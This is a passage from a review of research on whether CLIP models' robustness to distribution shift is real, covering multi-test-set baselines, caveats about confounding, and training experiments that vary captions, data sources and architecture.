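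However, this reversal is easy to obtain on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure and so resembles the training data of the ImageNet models more closely than that of the YFCC models. On ImageNet-R's renditions, controlling only for YFCC accuracy removed the YFCC models' advantage but did not reverse it, leaving the two groups with similar accuracy.

### Labelling web images by their captions

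Web datasets have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues had to build the second test set themselves. They searched the text attached to each image for ImageNet class names and kept the image only if the text matched exactly one class. For YFCC-15M, they searched the tags. LAION-15M, a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, has no tags, so they searched the whole caption. They then took 50 images from every class with at least 100 matches and removed those images from the training data. The YFCC test set has 22,550 images in 451 classes, and the LAION test set has 20,400 images in 408 classes.

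Nobody checked these labels by hand, and a caption can mention something that the picture does not show. Shi and colleagues accept that human labelling could give a better test set but argue that the automatic labels already produce reasonable results. Purely random errors would lower every model's score. Systematic errors could matter more, because a CLIP model trained on similar captions may have learned what kind of picture usually accompanies a word, even when the object itself is missing. This would raise its score on the web test set in a way that an ImageNet model could not match.

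The caption search also left out more than half of ImageNet's classes, and each comparison uses only the classes that all its test sets share. ObjectNet shares about 113 classes with ImageNet, so that comparison probably uses well under 100.

### From a line to a plane

Shi and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against both ID accuracies in three dimensions, again on the logit scale, and found that the points lay close to a plane. With x for accuracy on ImageNet and y for accuracy on the web test set, their baseline fit is

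β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

Ordinary least squares determines the weights w₁ and w₂ and the intercept b. Multi-ID effective robustness is the model's OOD accuracy minus β(x, y). A value of zero now means the model does as well on the shifted images as expected from its ImageNet and web accuracies together. The two plots in the reversal are side views of this plane, each hiding one ID accuracy.

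To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues needed many models with different combinations of the two accuracies. They trained ResNets on between 5% and 100% of each dataset, added three vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and discarded CLIP models with less than 5% ImageNet accuracy. They also trained models on mixtures, taking a fraction λ of one dataset and 1 − λ of the other, with λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. Because LAION-15M and YFCC-15M are much larger than ImageNet, even the mixture with half of each dataset contains about twelve web images for every ImageNet image. The YFCC comparison used 103 models and the LAION comparison used 107, more than half of them trained on mixtures.

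The next table shows how the results changed in the LAION comparison. Effective robustness values are group averages in percentage points, and R² is the share of variation in OOD accuracy that the baseline explains across all 107 models.

| OOD test set | LAION models: line | LAION models: plane | ImageNet models: line | ImageNet models: plane | R²: line | R²: plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
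| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | −1.21 | 0.05 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | −9.45 | −0.54 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | −7.63 | −0.72 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | −1.90 | 1.14 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | −5.05 | −0.02 | | |

The YFCC models' average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Their gains were smaller to begin with, particularly on sketches, where they were only 1.90 points above the line. R² on ImageNet-R was also already high, at 0.879, and rose to 0.965.

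These single-ID figures are not comparable with those from 2021. The earlier comparisons measured CLIP against a line fitted only to ImageNet models, whereas both of Shi and colleagues' fits include the CLIP models and the mixed-data models. Including the CLIP models raises the line, which halves their apparent effective robustness and makes that of the ImageNet models negative. The gap between the two groups is a better guide to the size of the gain before the correction. In the LAION comparison, this gap averages about 11 points with the line and 0.02 points with the plane.

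A plane has one more parameter than a line, which guaranteed some improvement in R² but not the size of the improvement on ImageNet-R or the change within the groups. The standard deviation among the LAION models on ImageNet-R fell from 8.84 points to 1.05. The plane helped much less on ObjectNet, where the ImageNet models still had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. Although their average was near 1, the plane's predictions for individual models were far off in both directions.

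### The same pattern without captions

The effect also appears in models trained without captions. Miller and colleagues had found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lie above the trend line for CIFAR-trained models on CIFAR-10 tests. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three CIFAR-like test sets, using 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models were ahead when the only control was CIFAR-10 accuracy, but behind when it was accuracy on ImageNet images mapped to CIFAR-10's classes. Controlling for both reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness from 2.58 points, with the CIFAR-10 control alone, to 0.04.

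All these models are standard classifiers, so neither a text encoder nor a contrastive objective can explain the ImageNet models' original lead. Training on data that do not match the test set on the horizontal axis is enough to create such a lead. The CIFAR comparison cannot show that this mismatch accounts for all of CLIP's lead, which is several times larger on renditions and sketches than any lead in that comparison.

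### Models left out of the fit

A baseline can fit its own models well and fail on others, so Shi and colleagues also applied the two baselines to models that were not used to fit them. They downloaded some of these, including SLIP models and OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The OpenCLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder and were trained on about 27 times as many pairs as the LAION models in the fit. SLIP adds SimCLR, a form of self-supervised training on images alone, to CLIP's objective. Others were Shi and colleagues' CLIP models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, either in the ordinary way or with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points.

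| Model and pre-training data | Average: line | Average: plane | ImageNet-R: plane | ImageNet-Sketch: plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 7.49 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 2.27 | 7.50 |
| WiSE-FT, LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 7.40 | 10.21 |
| OpenCLIP, YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 3.12 | 2.49 |
| CLIP from the SLIP team, YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −1.86 | −4.16 |
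| SLIP, YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | 5.75 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | −1.82 | 3.16 |
| WiSE-FT, YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 4.41 |

The first row is the best evidence for the plane. The line underestimated OpenCLIP's accuracy by 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane, fitted to models trained on far less data, came within 1.4 points on every test set except ImageNet-R, where it underestimated accuracy by 7.49 points. The average is only 1.30 partly because small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet offset that error. The OpenCLIP models barely differ from one another on ImageNet-R, so variation between checkpoints does not explain the error. But they share their architecture and training data, so they amount to little more than one observation.

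SLIP and WiSE-FT kept more of their effective robustness. WiSE-FT models pre-trained on LAION were still 10.21 points above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch, and SLIP models were 5.02 points above it on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what either method's training distribution is and which ID test sets would cover it. SLIP includes SimCLR training, which uses altered versions of the images, and WiSE-FT edits the weights after training.

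For some models, adding the second test set made the prediction worse. On ImageNet-Sketch, the average prediction error grew from 4.78 to 7.50 points for the ordinarily fine-tuned LAION models, and from 1.49 to 4.16 points for the SLIP team's own CLIP models. Fine-tuning probably raises accuracy on ImageNet while lowering it on web images, a combination that is rare among the models used to fit the plane.

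### What a plane can absorb

Group averages close to zero look like proof that the original gain was an artefact. An example with invented numbers suggests more caution. This is a piece of reasoning about the method, not an experimental result. Let x be ImageNet accuracy and y accuracy on the web test set, both already in logits, and suppose that the models fall into two groups:

- ImageNet-trained models have y = x − 2 and an OOD accuracy of x − 1.
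- Web-trained models have y = x + 2 and an OOD accuracy of x + 1.

Among models with 50% accuracy on ImageNet, where x = 0, the web-trained ones score 73% on the OOD test set and the ImageNet-trained ones score 27%. Among models with 50% on the web test set, where y = 0, the web-trained ones score 27% and the ImageNet-trained ones 73%, so the example reproduces the reversal. The plane 0.5x + 0.5y fits both groups exactly, since 0.5x + 0.5(x − 2) = x − 1 for the ImageNet-trained models and 0.5x + 0.5(x + 2) = x + 1 for the web-trained ones. R² is therefore 1, and every model has a multi-ID effective robustness of zero.

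The plane fits equally well whatever the reason for the offset, because the two groups form parallel lines in three dimensions, and any two parallel lines lie in a common plane. The web-trained models might be ahead at equal ImageNet accuracy because the ImageNet test set favors models trained on ImageNet, because the web data contain many sketches, or because varied data helped them generalize to styles absent from their training data.

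The offset can also be large enough that the web-trained models lead whichever test set is the control. Suppose OOD accuracy is x + 3 for the web-trained models and x − 3 for the others, and everything else stays the same. The web-trained models then lead by 6 logits at equal ImageNet accuracy and by 2 at equal web accuracy. Yet the plane −0.5x + 1.5y fits every model exactly, so their multi-ID effective robustness is again zero. The negative weight on ImageNet accuracy would be a warning sign in such a case, so the fitted weights and the two single-ID plots are worth reading alongside the residuals.

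The same ambiguity appears if we drop the web test set from the original example and predict OOD accuracy as x plus 1 for web-trained models and x minus 1 for ImageNet-trained ones. This baseline fits as well as the plane, so we can't use R² to choose between them. But it describes the offset as a gain from web training, which is what most people mean by effective robustness, while the plane describes it as the expected result of higher web accuracy.

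### What the mixed-data models add

Real data also include a third group, models trained on a mixture, and two parallel lines do not determine where these models will fall. In the example, such a model might have y = x + 0.4. It lies on the plane only if its OOD accuracy is x + 0.2, so its OOD accuracy has to change by half as much as its web accuracy. If a few web images were enough to produce the whole OOD gain, or if the gain came from the contrastive objective regardless of the data, the mixed-data models would be off the plane.

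The models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION data were close to the plane. In the LAION comparison, their multi-ID effective robustness averaged 0.16 points, and the standard deviation of their effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 8.43 points with the line to 1.32 with the plane. Because these models had helped to fit the plane, Shi and colleagues also fitted it using only the models trained on one of the two datasets. The average error for the mixed models then rose from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R and from 2.03 to 2.62 on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane therefore still predicted the mixed models well on both test sets, where the single line's average errors over all the models were 9.23 and 7.90 points.

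On ObjectNet, the error for the mixtures rose from 1.47 points to 2.91, no better than the single line's average error of 2.88 points across all 107 models. So the evidence from mixtures is good for renditions and sketches but weak for unusual angles and backgrounds.

This answers part of the geometric objection. As the training data change, the OOD gain grows roughly in step with accuracy on web images. A fixed bonus for using captions or a contrastive objective would not vary in this way. The result also fits an earlier finding from *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues), which compared six public web datasets. As *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) summarises it, a model trained on combined sources had effective robustness between the values for the separate sources.

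The mixtures cannot show which property of the web data is responsible, because every LAION sample contains ordinary photographs, drawings, varied backgrounds and noisy captions in roughly constant proportions. Adding more LAION data raises web accuracy and OOD accuracy together, whichever of these properties is the cause. Separating them would require training sets in which one property changes while the others stay fixed.

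### A confounder or the breadth itself

The dispute is about whether accuracy on the second test set is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder is an outside factor that distorts the comparison and needs to be held constant, while a mediator is a step through which the cause has its effect. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. A study that compares only treated and untreated patients with equal blood pressure will find no effect, because it has controlled for the way the drug works. Similarly, if web data make a model good at recognising varied pictures, and this breadth also helps with sketches and odd angles, then comparing only models with equal accuracy on the second test set removes the benefit.

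Independent evidence suggests that ImageNet overstates the accuracy of models trained on it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) searched LAION-400M for captions that match ImageNet's class names and definitions, producing LAIONet, a set of 822,000 images in 915 classes. ImageNet-trained models were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Images of the same class also varied more in LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how the images were selected. ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate and tended to keep stereotypical views, whereas a caption search selects images without regard to how they look. As evidence, they show that versions of ImageNetV2 with less agreement among annotators resemble LAIONet more closely.

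Duplicate images slightly increase the advantage that ImageNet-trained models have on ImageNet's own test set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images have near-copies in ImageNet's training set, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M. Even if models would have misclassified all of these images without the near-copies, duplicates would account for less than 3 percentage points of the advantage.

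The confounder is real, but the same study also supports the opposite reading. The ImageNet models lost accuracy on LAIONet, the more varied collection, while CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2% between ImageNet and LAIONet. This would count as robustness if LAIONet were one of the shifted test sets. Shirali and Hardt warn that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet because they used CLIP's text encoder to select the captions. LAION-400M has a similar bias because its makers had already used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text did not match, and this filter also affects Shi and colleagues' LAION test set.

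Shi and colleagues justify their control by assuming that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD test sets. This is plausible for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where ImageNet models lose several times as much accuracy as on LAIONet, but doubtful for ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues measured a drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, only slightly more than the drop on LAIONet, so LAIONet, the "ID" control, is about as large a shift for an ImageNet model as ImageNetV2.

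The LAION test set may itself contain many renditions, such as drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates, using an automatic classifier with a strict threshold, that renditions make up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION-400M and 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With a looser threshold, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. Shi and colleagues sampled their test images from the same collection and did not filter them by style. If the proportions carried over, between 1,600 and 2,800 of the 20,400 images in the LAION test set would be renditions. Accuracy on that set would then partly measure the skill that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test, so we would expect it to predict accuracy on them. This is an inference, since nobody has reported the style of the images in that test set. A large share of renditions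 would help explain why the second test set improved the fit greatly for LAION but only modestly for YFCC, which comes from a photo-sharing site and probably contains fewer drawings.

Shi and colleagues' results rule out an extra benefit of CLIP training that appears only under shift and not in accuracy on ordinary web images, except perhaps for the OpenCLIP models' 7.49 points on ImageNet-R. But at equal ImageNet accuracy, a model trained on LAION still labels far more sketches correctly than an ImageNet classifier, and this is usually what matters to someone choosing between the two.

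### Limits of the method

The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it works only when those data are public, a limit Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The models with the most famous gains, ALIGN, BASIC and OpenAI's CLIP, were all trained on private data. The claim that their gains are an artefact therefore rests on analogy with the models trained on YFCC and LAION.

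Shi and colleagues also point out that the OOD test sets may no longer be OOD for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Adding an ID test set does not address this, because it changes the baseline but not the OOD test sets. The approach also assumes that the accuracies of models trained on the same dataset fall along a line. This fails for some shifts, and they suggest using the approach only where the line fits well enough. Comparing three or more training sets at once would in principle require an ID test set for each and many more trained models, so they compared two at a time.

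They do not recommend using the plane to rank models trained on the same data. For their LAION models, rankings by the plane sometimes conflicted with rankings by a line based on the LAION test set. The rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) was 0.65 on ImageNet-R but −0.49 on ImageNetV2. They advise reporting both kinds of effective robustness.

### Replies in later work

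Several later studies have kept ImageNet as the only ID test set. Crabbé and colleagues note that no model was significantly more robust than the others once YFCC served as an additional source distribution, and say they will "therefore" concentrate on shifts from ImageNet, where CLIP's advantage is beyond doubt. (They describe the test as covering all five variants, but Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A.) They narrow the question rather than rebut the result. They also reach the same conclusion with a second measure, average accuracy on the variants divided by ImageNet accuracy, but it has the same problem because ImageNet is in the denominator.

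*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise reports that all the CLIP models it covers have higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) set out to question CLIP's robustness, but they change the training images instead of the baseline and still plot effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy alone.

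Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism in *LCA-on-the-Line*, but object that using several ID test sets requires several rounds of evaluation. They instead replace ImageNet accuracy with a measure of how bad a model's ImageNet mistakes are. WordNet arranges the classes in a tree, where any two classes have a lowest common ancestor (LCA). Mistaking an ostrich for a flamingo is a small error because their LCA is a nearby node for birds, while mistaking it for a lion is a larger one. The LCA distance is the information content of the true class minus that of the LCA, averaged over the images the model gets wrong. A ResNet-50 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet has an average distance of 6.54. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder has only 57.9% accuracy, but its distance is 6.33, so its mistakes are slightly milder. It is also more accurate on ImageNet-R, with 56.2% against 36.1%.

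Across 36 ImageNet models and 39 image-text models, ImageNet accuracy explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on two harder test sets, ImageNet-R (R² = 0.02) and ImageNet-Sketch (R² = 0.075). Using LCA distance as the predictor raised R² to 0.78 and 0.82 on these test sets, and from 0.27 to 0.92 on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, LCA distance did much worse than ImageNet accuracy, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.96. The method needs no knowledge of the training data, so it also applies to OpenAI's models. However, the 75 models are not independent observations, since they include checkpoints from consecutive passes of the same training runs.

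Both groups found a quantity that puts CLIP and ImageNet models on a common trend, but they interpret it in nearly opposite ways. Shi, Carlini and colleagues take the common plane to mean that CLIP has no effective robustness gain. *LCA-on-the-Line* also describes the usual effective robustness of image-text models as inflated, but it treats their milder mistakes as a sign that they have learned transferable features, which may explain why they generalise better. The geometric caution applies here too, because two well-separated groups can produce a high R² on any measure that orders them correctly.

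## Training experiments that isolate the cause of the gains

Several groups have trained their own models, changing one factor at a time, to find out which difference between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier produces the gain. Most compare single-ID effective robustness, with ImageNet as the ID test set. If models trained on the same images fall on the same line whether the images come with captions or labels, captions are not the source of the gain. The choice of images matters if the same training method produces different lines on different images.

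Few laboratories can afford such experiments at full scale. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI trained one of its ResNet-based CLIP models for 18 days on 592 GPUs. Most of the experiments use 15 million images or fewer, and the resulting CLIP models often score only 30 to 40% on ImageNet. The experiments rely on Miller and colleagues' finding that more data from the same source moves a model along the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

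### The same images with captions and with labels

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of the captions, they needed images with both a class label and the text originally posted with them. No suitable dataset existed, so they built ImageNet-Captions.

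The researchers started from a 2011 release of ImageNet that still listed the web address of every image. They kept the Flickr photographs in the benchmark's 1,000 classes and retrieved each one's title, description and tags from Flickr. They then dropped images outside the standard training set and text with profanity, which left 463,622 images, more than a third of that training set. For 94% of these images, the text contains the class name.

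Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these pairs, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%, so they also trained weaker classifiers on subsets of the images to make the comparison fair. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model trained on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
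|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, Flickr text | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP, sentences made from the labels | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

Interpolating between the two small classifiers predicts that a classifier with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would average about 12.1% on the four shifted test sets. CLIP averages 11.7%. It does somewhat better than predicted on ObjectNet and somewhat worse on sketches, but it shows nothing like the gains of the released models. In Crabbé and colleagues' survey, the CLIP ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as this model but averaged about 8 points more on the five variants. The two models have the same architecture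 and training method but were trained on different images.

In the last row of the table, the captions contain only the label, in sentences such as "A photo of a {label}." CLIP then scores slightly higher than the classifier on ImageNet but lower on all four shifted test sets. The free text therefore made ImageNet's classes harder to learn, and removing it did not reduce robustness.

Because 463,622 captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much about language, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but the model stayed on the same trend.

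The comparison is imperfect because the CLIP models and the classifiers used different optimizers and trained for different numbers of passes through the data. These differences probably matter little, since such settings rarely moved a model off its line in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

### Web images without a text encoder

The ImageNet-Captions experiment shows that training with captions does not create robustness when the images come from ImageNet. Captions might still be necessary for a model to gain robustness from web images. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a dataset that does give CLIP positive effective robustness, by training a model that never uses a text encoder.

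Fang and colleagues began with an image encoder that the SLIP team had trained on the pictures in YFCC-15M using SimCLR. This method makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give the two versions similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. Fang and colleagues then searched the pictures' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and their synonyms, and kept only the images that matched exactly one class. This left 1.69 million labelled images, 11.4% of the dataset, on which they fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier. Class sizes ranged from a single image to 280,351, and drawing from the classes equally often during training proved essential. In one configuration, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%.

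The finished model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the pairs, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. According to Crabbé and colleagues' line, the difference in ImageNet accuracy alone would lower average accuracy under shift by about 0.8 points, which is most of the 1.1-point gap. The two models therefore have nearly the same effective robustness.

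This experiment still uses language, since the labels came from text that Flickr users wrote, but simple string matching replaced everything that CLIP's text encoder learns. SimCLR is a more serious concern. SLIP also uses it and kept more of its effective robustness than CLIP did in Shi and colleagues' re-analysis, so some of the classifier's robustness could come from SimCLR and not from the images. Training the classifier from random weights would settle this, but the best such model that Fang and colleagues list reached only 5.7% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

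### Prompts, loss functions and dataset size

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on one trained CLIP model. They put the class name in OpenAI's sentence templates, surrounded it with random words, or used it alone. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of templates and the number of synonyms per class. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

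They also looked at three contrastive methods that learn from images alone, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, and found that models trained this way on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. This is weak evidence on its own, because such models must be fitted to ImageNet's labels, and that fitting reduces CLIP's effective robustness too. A better test is the CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained with CLIP's own loss on all of ImageNet, using sentences made from the labels. It reached 76.6% accuracy, the level of a good ResNet-50, and was no more robust than a classifier. It remains unexplained why masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture and do not use a contrastive loss, had more effective robustness than the contrastive methods, though much less than CLIP.

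On the effect of training set size, Fang and colleagues mostly cite earlier subsampling experiments by Taori and Miller. Those experiments shrank conventional datasets, so they don't establish that growing a web dataset from 15 million to 400 million pairs also has no effect. Crabbé and colleagues' survey allows a rough check. In logits, their CLIP ResNet-50 is about 0.9 above the line whether it was trained on the 12 million pairs of CC-12M or on OpenAI's 400 million. OpenAI's model has the larger gain in percentage points only because it is more accurate. The same network trained on YFCC-15M is about 0.55 above the line, although YFCC-15M is larger than CC-12M. In these three cases, the height above the line varies with the data source and shows no sign of growing with the number of pairs.

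### Six sources of web data

If the data determine robustness, different web datasets should give different results. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six datasets: YFCC, LAION, CC-12M, RedCaps from Reddit, WIT from Wikipedia, and one from the stock-image agency Shutterstock. The datasets ranged from 5 million image-text pairs for WIT to 15.5 million each for LAION and Shutterstock. They varied the amount of data and the settings to obtain a line for each source instead of a single point.

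On ImageNetV2, all six lines nearly coincide. On the other test sets they separate, and their order varies. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. The carefully curated Wikipedia data did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model trained on two sources has robustness between that of models trained on each source alone. They held the total at 15 million pairs and gradually replaced YFCC data with LAION data, and the line relating accuracy on the shifted test set to ImageNet accuracy moved smoothly from the YFCC line to the LAION line. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as using 7.5 million from each source. This is more direct evidence that size alone does not raise effective robustness,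 at least over a doubling. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on every shifted test set than the best single source for that test set.

ResNets trained without captions, on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 (a related dataset that includes shrunken ImageNet pictures), also fell between the lines for the two separate datasets. Ensembles that average the output scores of two CLIP models, each trained on a different source, likewise fell between the lines for their two sources. An equally weighted ensemble fell on the line of a single model trained on both sources, so someone choosing training data can estimate the robustness of a mixture without training on it.

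Adding a second data source does not necessarily make a model worse in practice. A model trained on 30 million pairs from both sources may still label more sketches correctly than one trained only on the 15 million from the better source.

### Matching CLIP with 2.4 million images

If captions and a huge dataset are unnecessary, a modest labelled dataset with the right images should be enough to match CLIP's results. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 of ImageNet's classes in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They built JANuS, a dataset in which every image has both a label and a caption, from ImageNet, the labelled collection OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. For the ImageNet part, they checked more than 50,000 additional Flickr photographs by hand. They report that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP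 ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million.

In these experiments, robustness means average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, not effective robustness. The results also include accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so we can make part of the comparison that effective robustness requires. All the models in the table are ResNet-50 classifiers trained without a text encoder.

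| Training data | Images (millions, approx.) | ImageNet, 100 classes (%) | Mean of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet part of JANuS | 0.12 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages parts | 0.24 | 90.4 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet and LAION parts | 0.48 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| Standard ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 | 90.8 | 65.6 |
| JANuS with additional YFCC images | 2.4 | 92.7 | 70.2 |

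The model trained on standard ImageNet is the most accurate on ordinary photographs, but the JANuS model trained on a similar number of images is 15 points more accurate under distribution shift. A baseline in which accuracy under shift rises with accuracy on ordinary photographs can't predict this result, so the JANuS models have positive effective robustness relative to the ImageNet model, even though they were trained without captions or a contrastive loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the ImageNet model had to learn 1,000 classes and the JANuS models only 100.

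The match with CLIP is less certain. Feuer and colleagues also split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten groups of 100, and CLIP averaged 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.8% under shift. The groups are not the same 100 classes as in JANuS, so the comparison is only approximate. The JANuS model scored 93% on ImageNet and 70% under shift, so if CLIP's averages hold for the JANuS classes, CLIP still has the higher effective robustness. The smaller model matches CLIP's raw accuracy under shift partly because it classifies those 100 classes better.

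The figure of 2.4 million images also slightly understates the data involved. The winning model's name in the full results indicates that a CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled its training images, and the count excludes that CLIP model's own training data. A CLIP model also filtered the LAION data. However, the overall result does not depend on CLIP labels. A ResNet-50 averaged 65.5% under shift after training on about 1.1 million images labelled by human annotators and a Swin transformer, which is a conventional image classifier. The average fell to 59.4% when labels from caption matching replaced the Swin labels.

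Feuer and colleagues also compared captions with labels. On the small ImageNet subset, a CLIP model trained on sentences made from the true labels averaged about 42% accuracy under shift, similar to the classifier, even when they scrambled the word order. CLIP training gave no advantage at any scale they tested, and the classifiers outperformed it when trained on more data.

### When captions help

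Unlike the two earlier groups, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found a clear benefit from captions. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, they compared CLIP with the image-only method SimCLR after removing as many other differences as they could. Both models used a ResNet-50, the same images and the same image alterations.

They then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features for each of 12 other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or pets, and averaged the accuracies. After training on COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with five careful human-written descriptions each, SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when training used a random choice of an image's five descriptions at each step instead of the same one every time.

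The benefit depended on the amount of data and the quality of the text. Captions lowered accuracy on small datasets and raised it on large ones, with the crossover at about 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions (a set of cleaned-up web captions), and 500,000 for Flickr data from YFCC. Flickr users seldom describe what is visible in the picture, and Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one COCO caption is worth five from YFCC. When they replaced the original text with descriptions from an automatic captioning model, CLIP models trained on YFCC or Conceptual Captions caught up with the one trained on COCO. Beyond the crossover, SimCLR did not catch up with CLIP even with additional images.

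The crossover for Flickr text is relevant to ImageNet-Captions, which has 463,622 images and takes its captions from Flickr. Captions may not yet improve the features at that size, so it would be less surprising that they did not improve robustness. This objection is fairly weak, because nearly all the texts in ImageNet-Captions name the object, unlike typical Flickr captions, and because OpenAI's fully trained text encoder did not help either.

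Santurkar and colleagues measured how useful a model's features are for new tasks after fitting a classifier, not effective robustness. Captions can give a model better features, and so move it up its line, without shifting the line. Fang and colleagues emphasise that captions also make it possible to train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes.

### A claim for architecture

In the more recent *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) attribute part of CLIP's robustness to the type of network. They replaced both of CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, whereas a Mamba network reads the input in sequence and updates a running summary. They trained these models and several transformer-based ones on CC-12M. The Mamba models averaged 34.8% and 35.2% accuracy on five ImageNet variants, against 33.2%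 for the best transformer. The researchers conclude that architecture can outweigh the amount of data.

Shabtay and colleagues do not control for ImageNet accuracy, although they report it for one of their two Mamba models. That model scored 43.5% on ImageNet, against 40.7% for the best transformer, so any baseline fit would predict a higher average under shift for the Mamba model. Unlike the usual set, their five variants leave out ObjectNet and include ImageNet-O, which tests whether classifiers notice unfamiliar kinds of object. Most of the Mamba model's lead in average accuracy under shift comes from ImageNet-O, where it scored 49.8% and the transformer 40.1%. On the other four variants, the two models averaged 31.6% and 31.5%. Since the Mamba model's ImageNet accuracy is higher and its average on those four is almost the same, it has, if anything, slightly lower effective robustness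 than the transformer.

The claim about data also rests on ImageNet-O. Both Mamba models beat a CLIP model that was trained on the two billion pairs of LAION-2B and scored 42.3%. But the transformer trained on CC-12M came within about 2 points of that CLIP model with less than a hundredth of the data. The amount of training data therefore seems to matter unusually little on ImageNet-O, whatever the architecture, and a win there is little evidence of robustness to sketches or odd angles. All the image encoders had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so these models are a poor test of zero-shot robustness.

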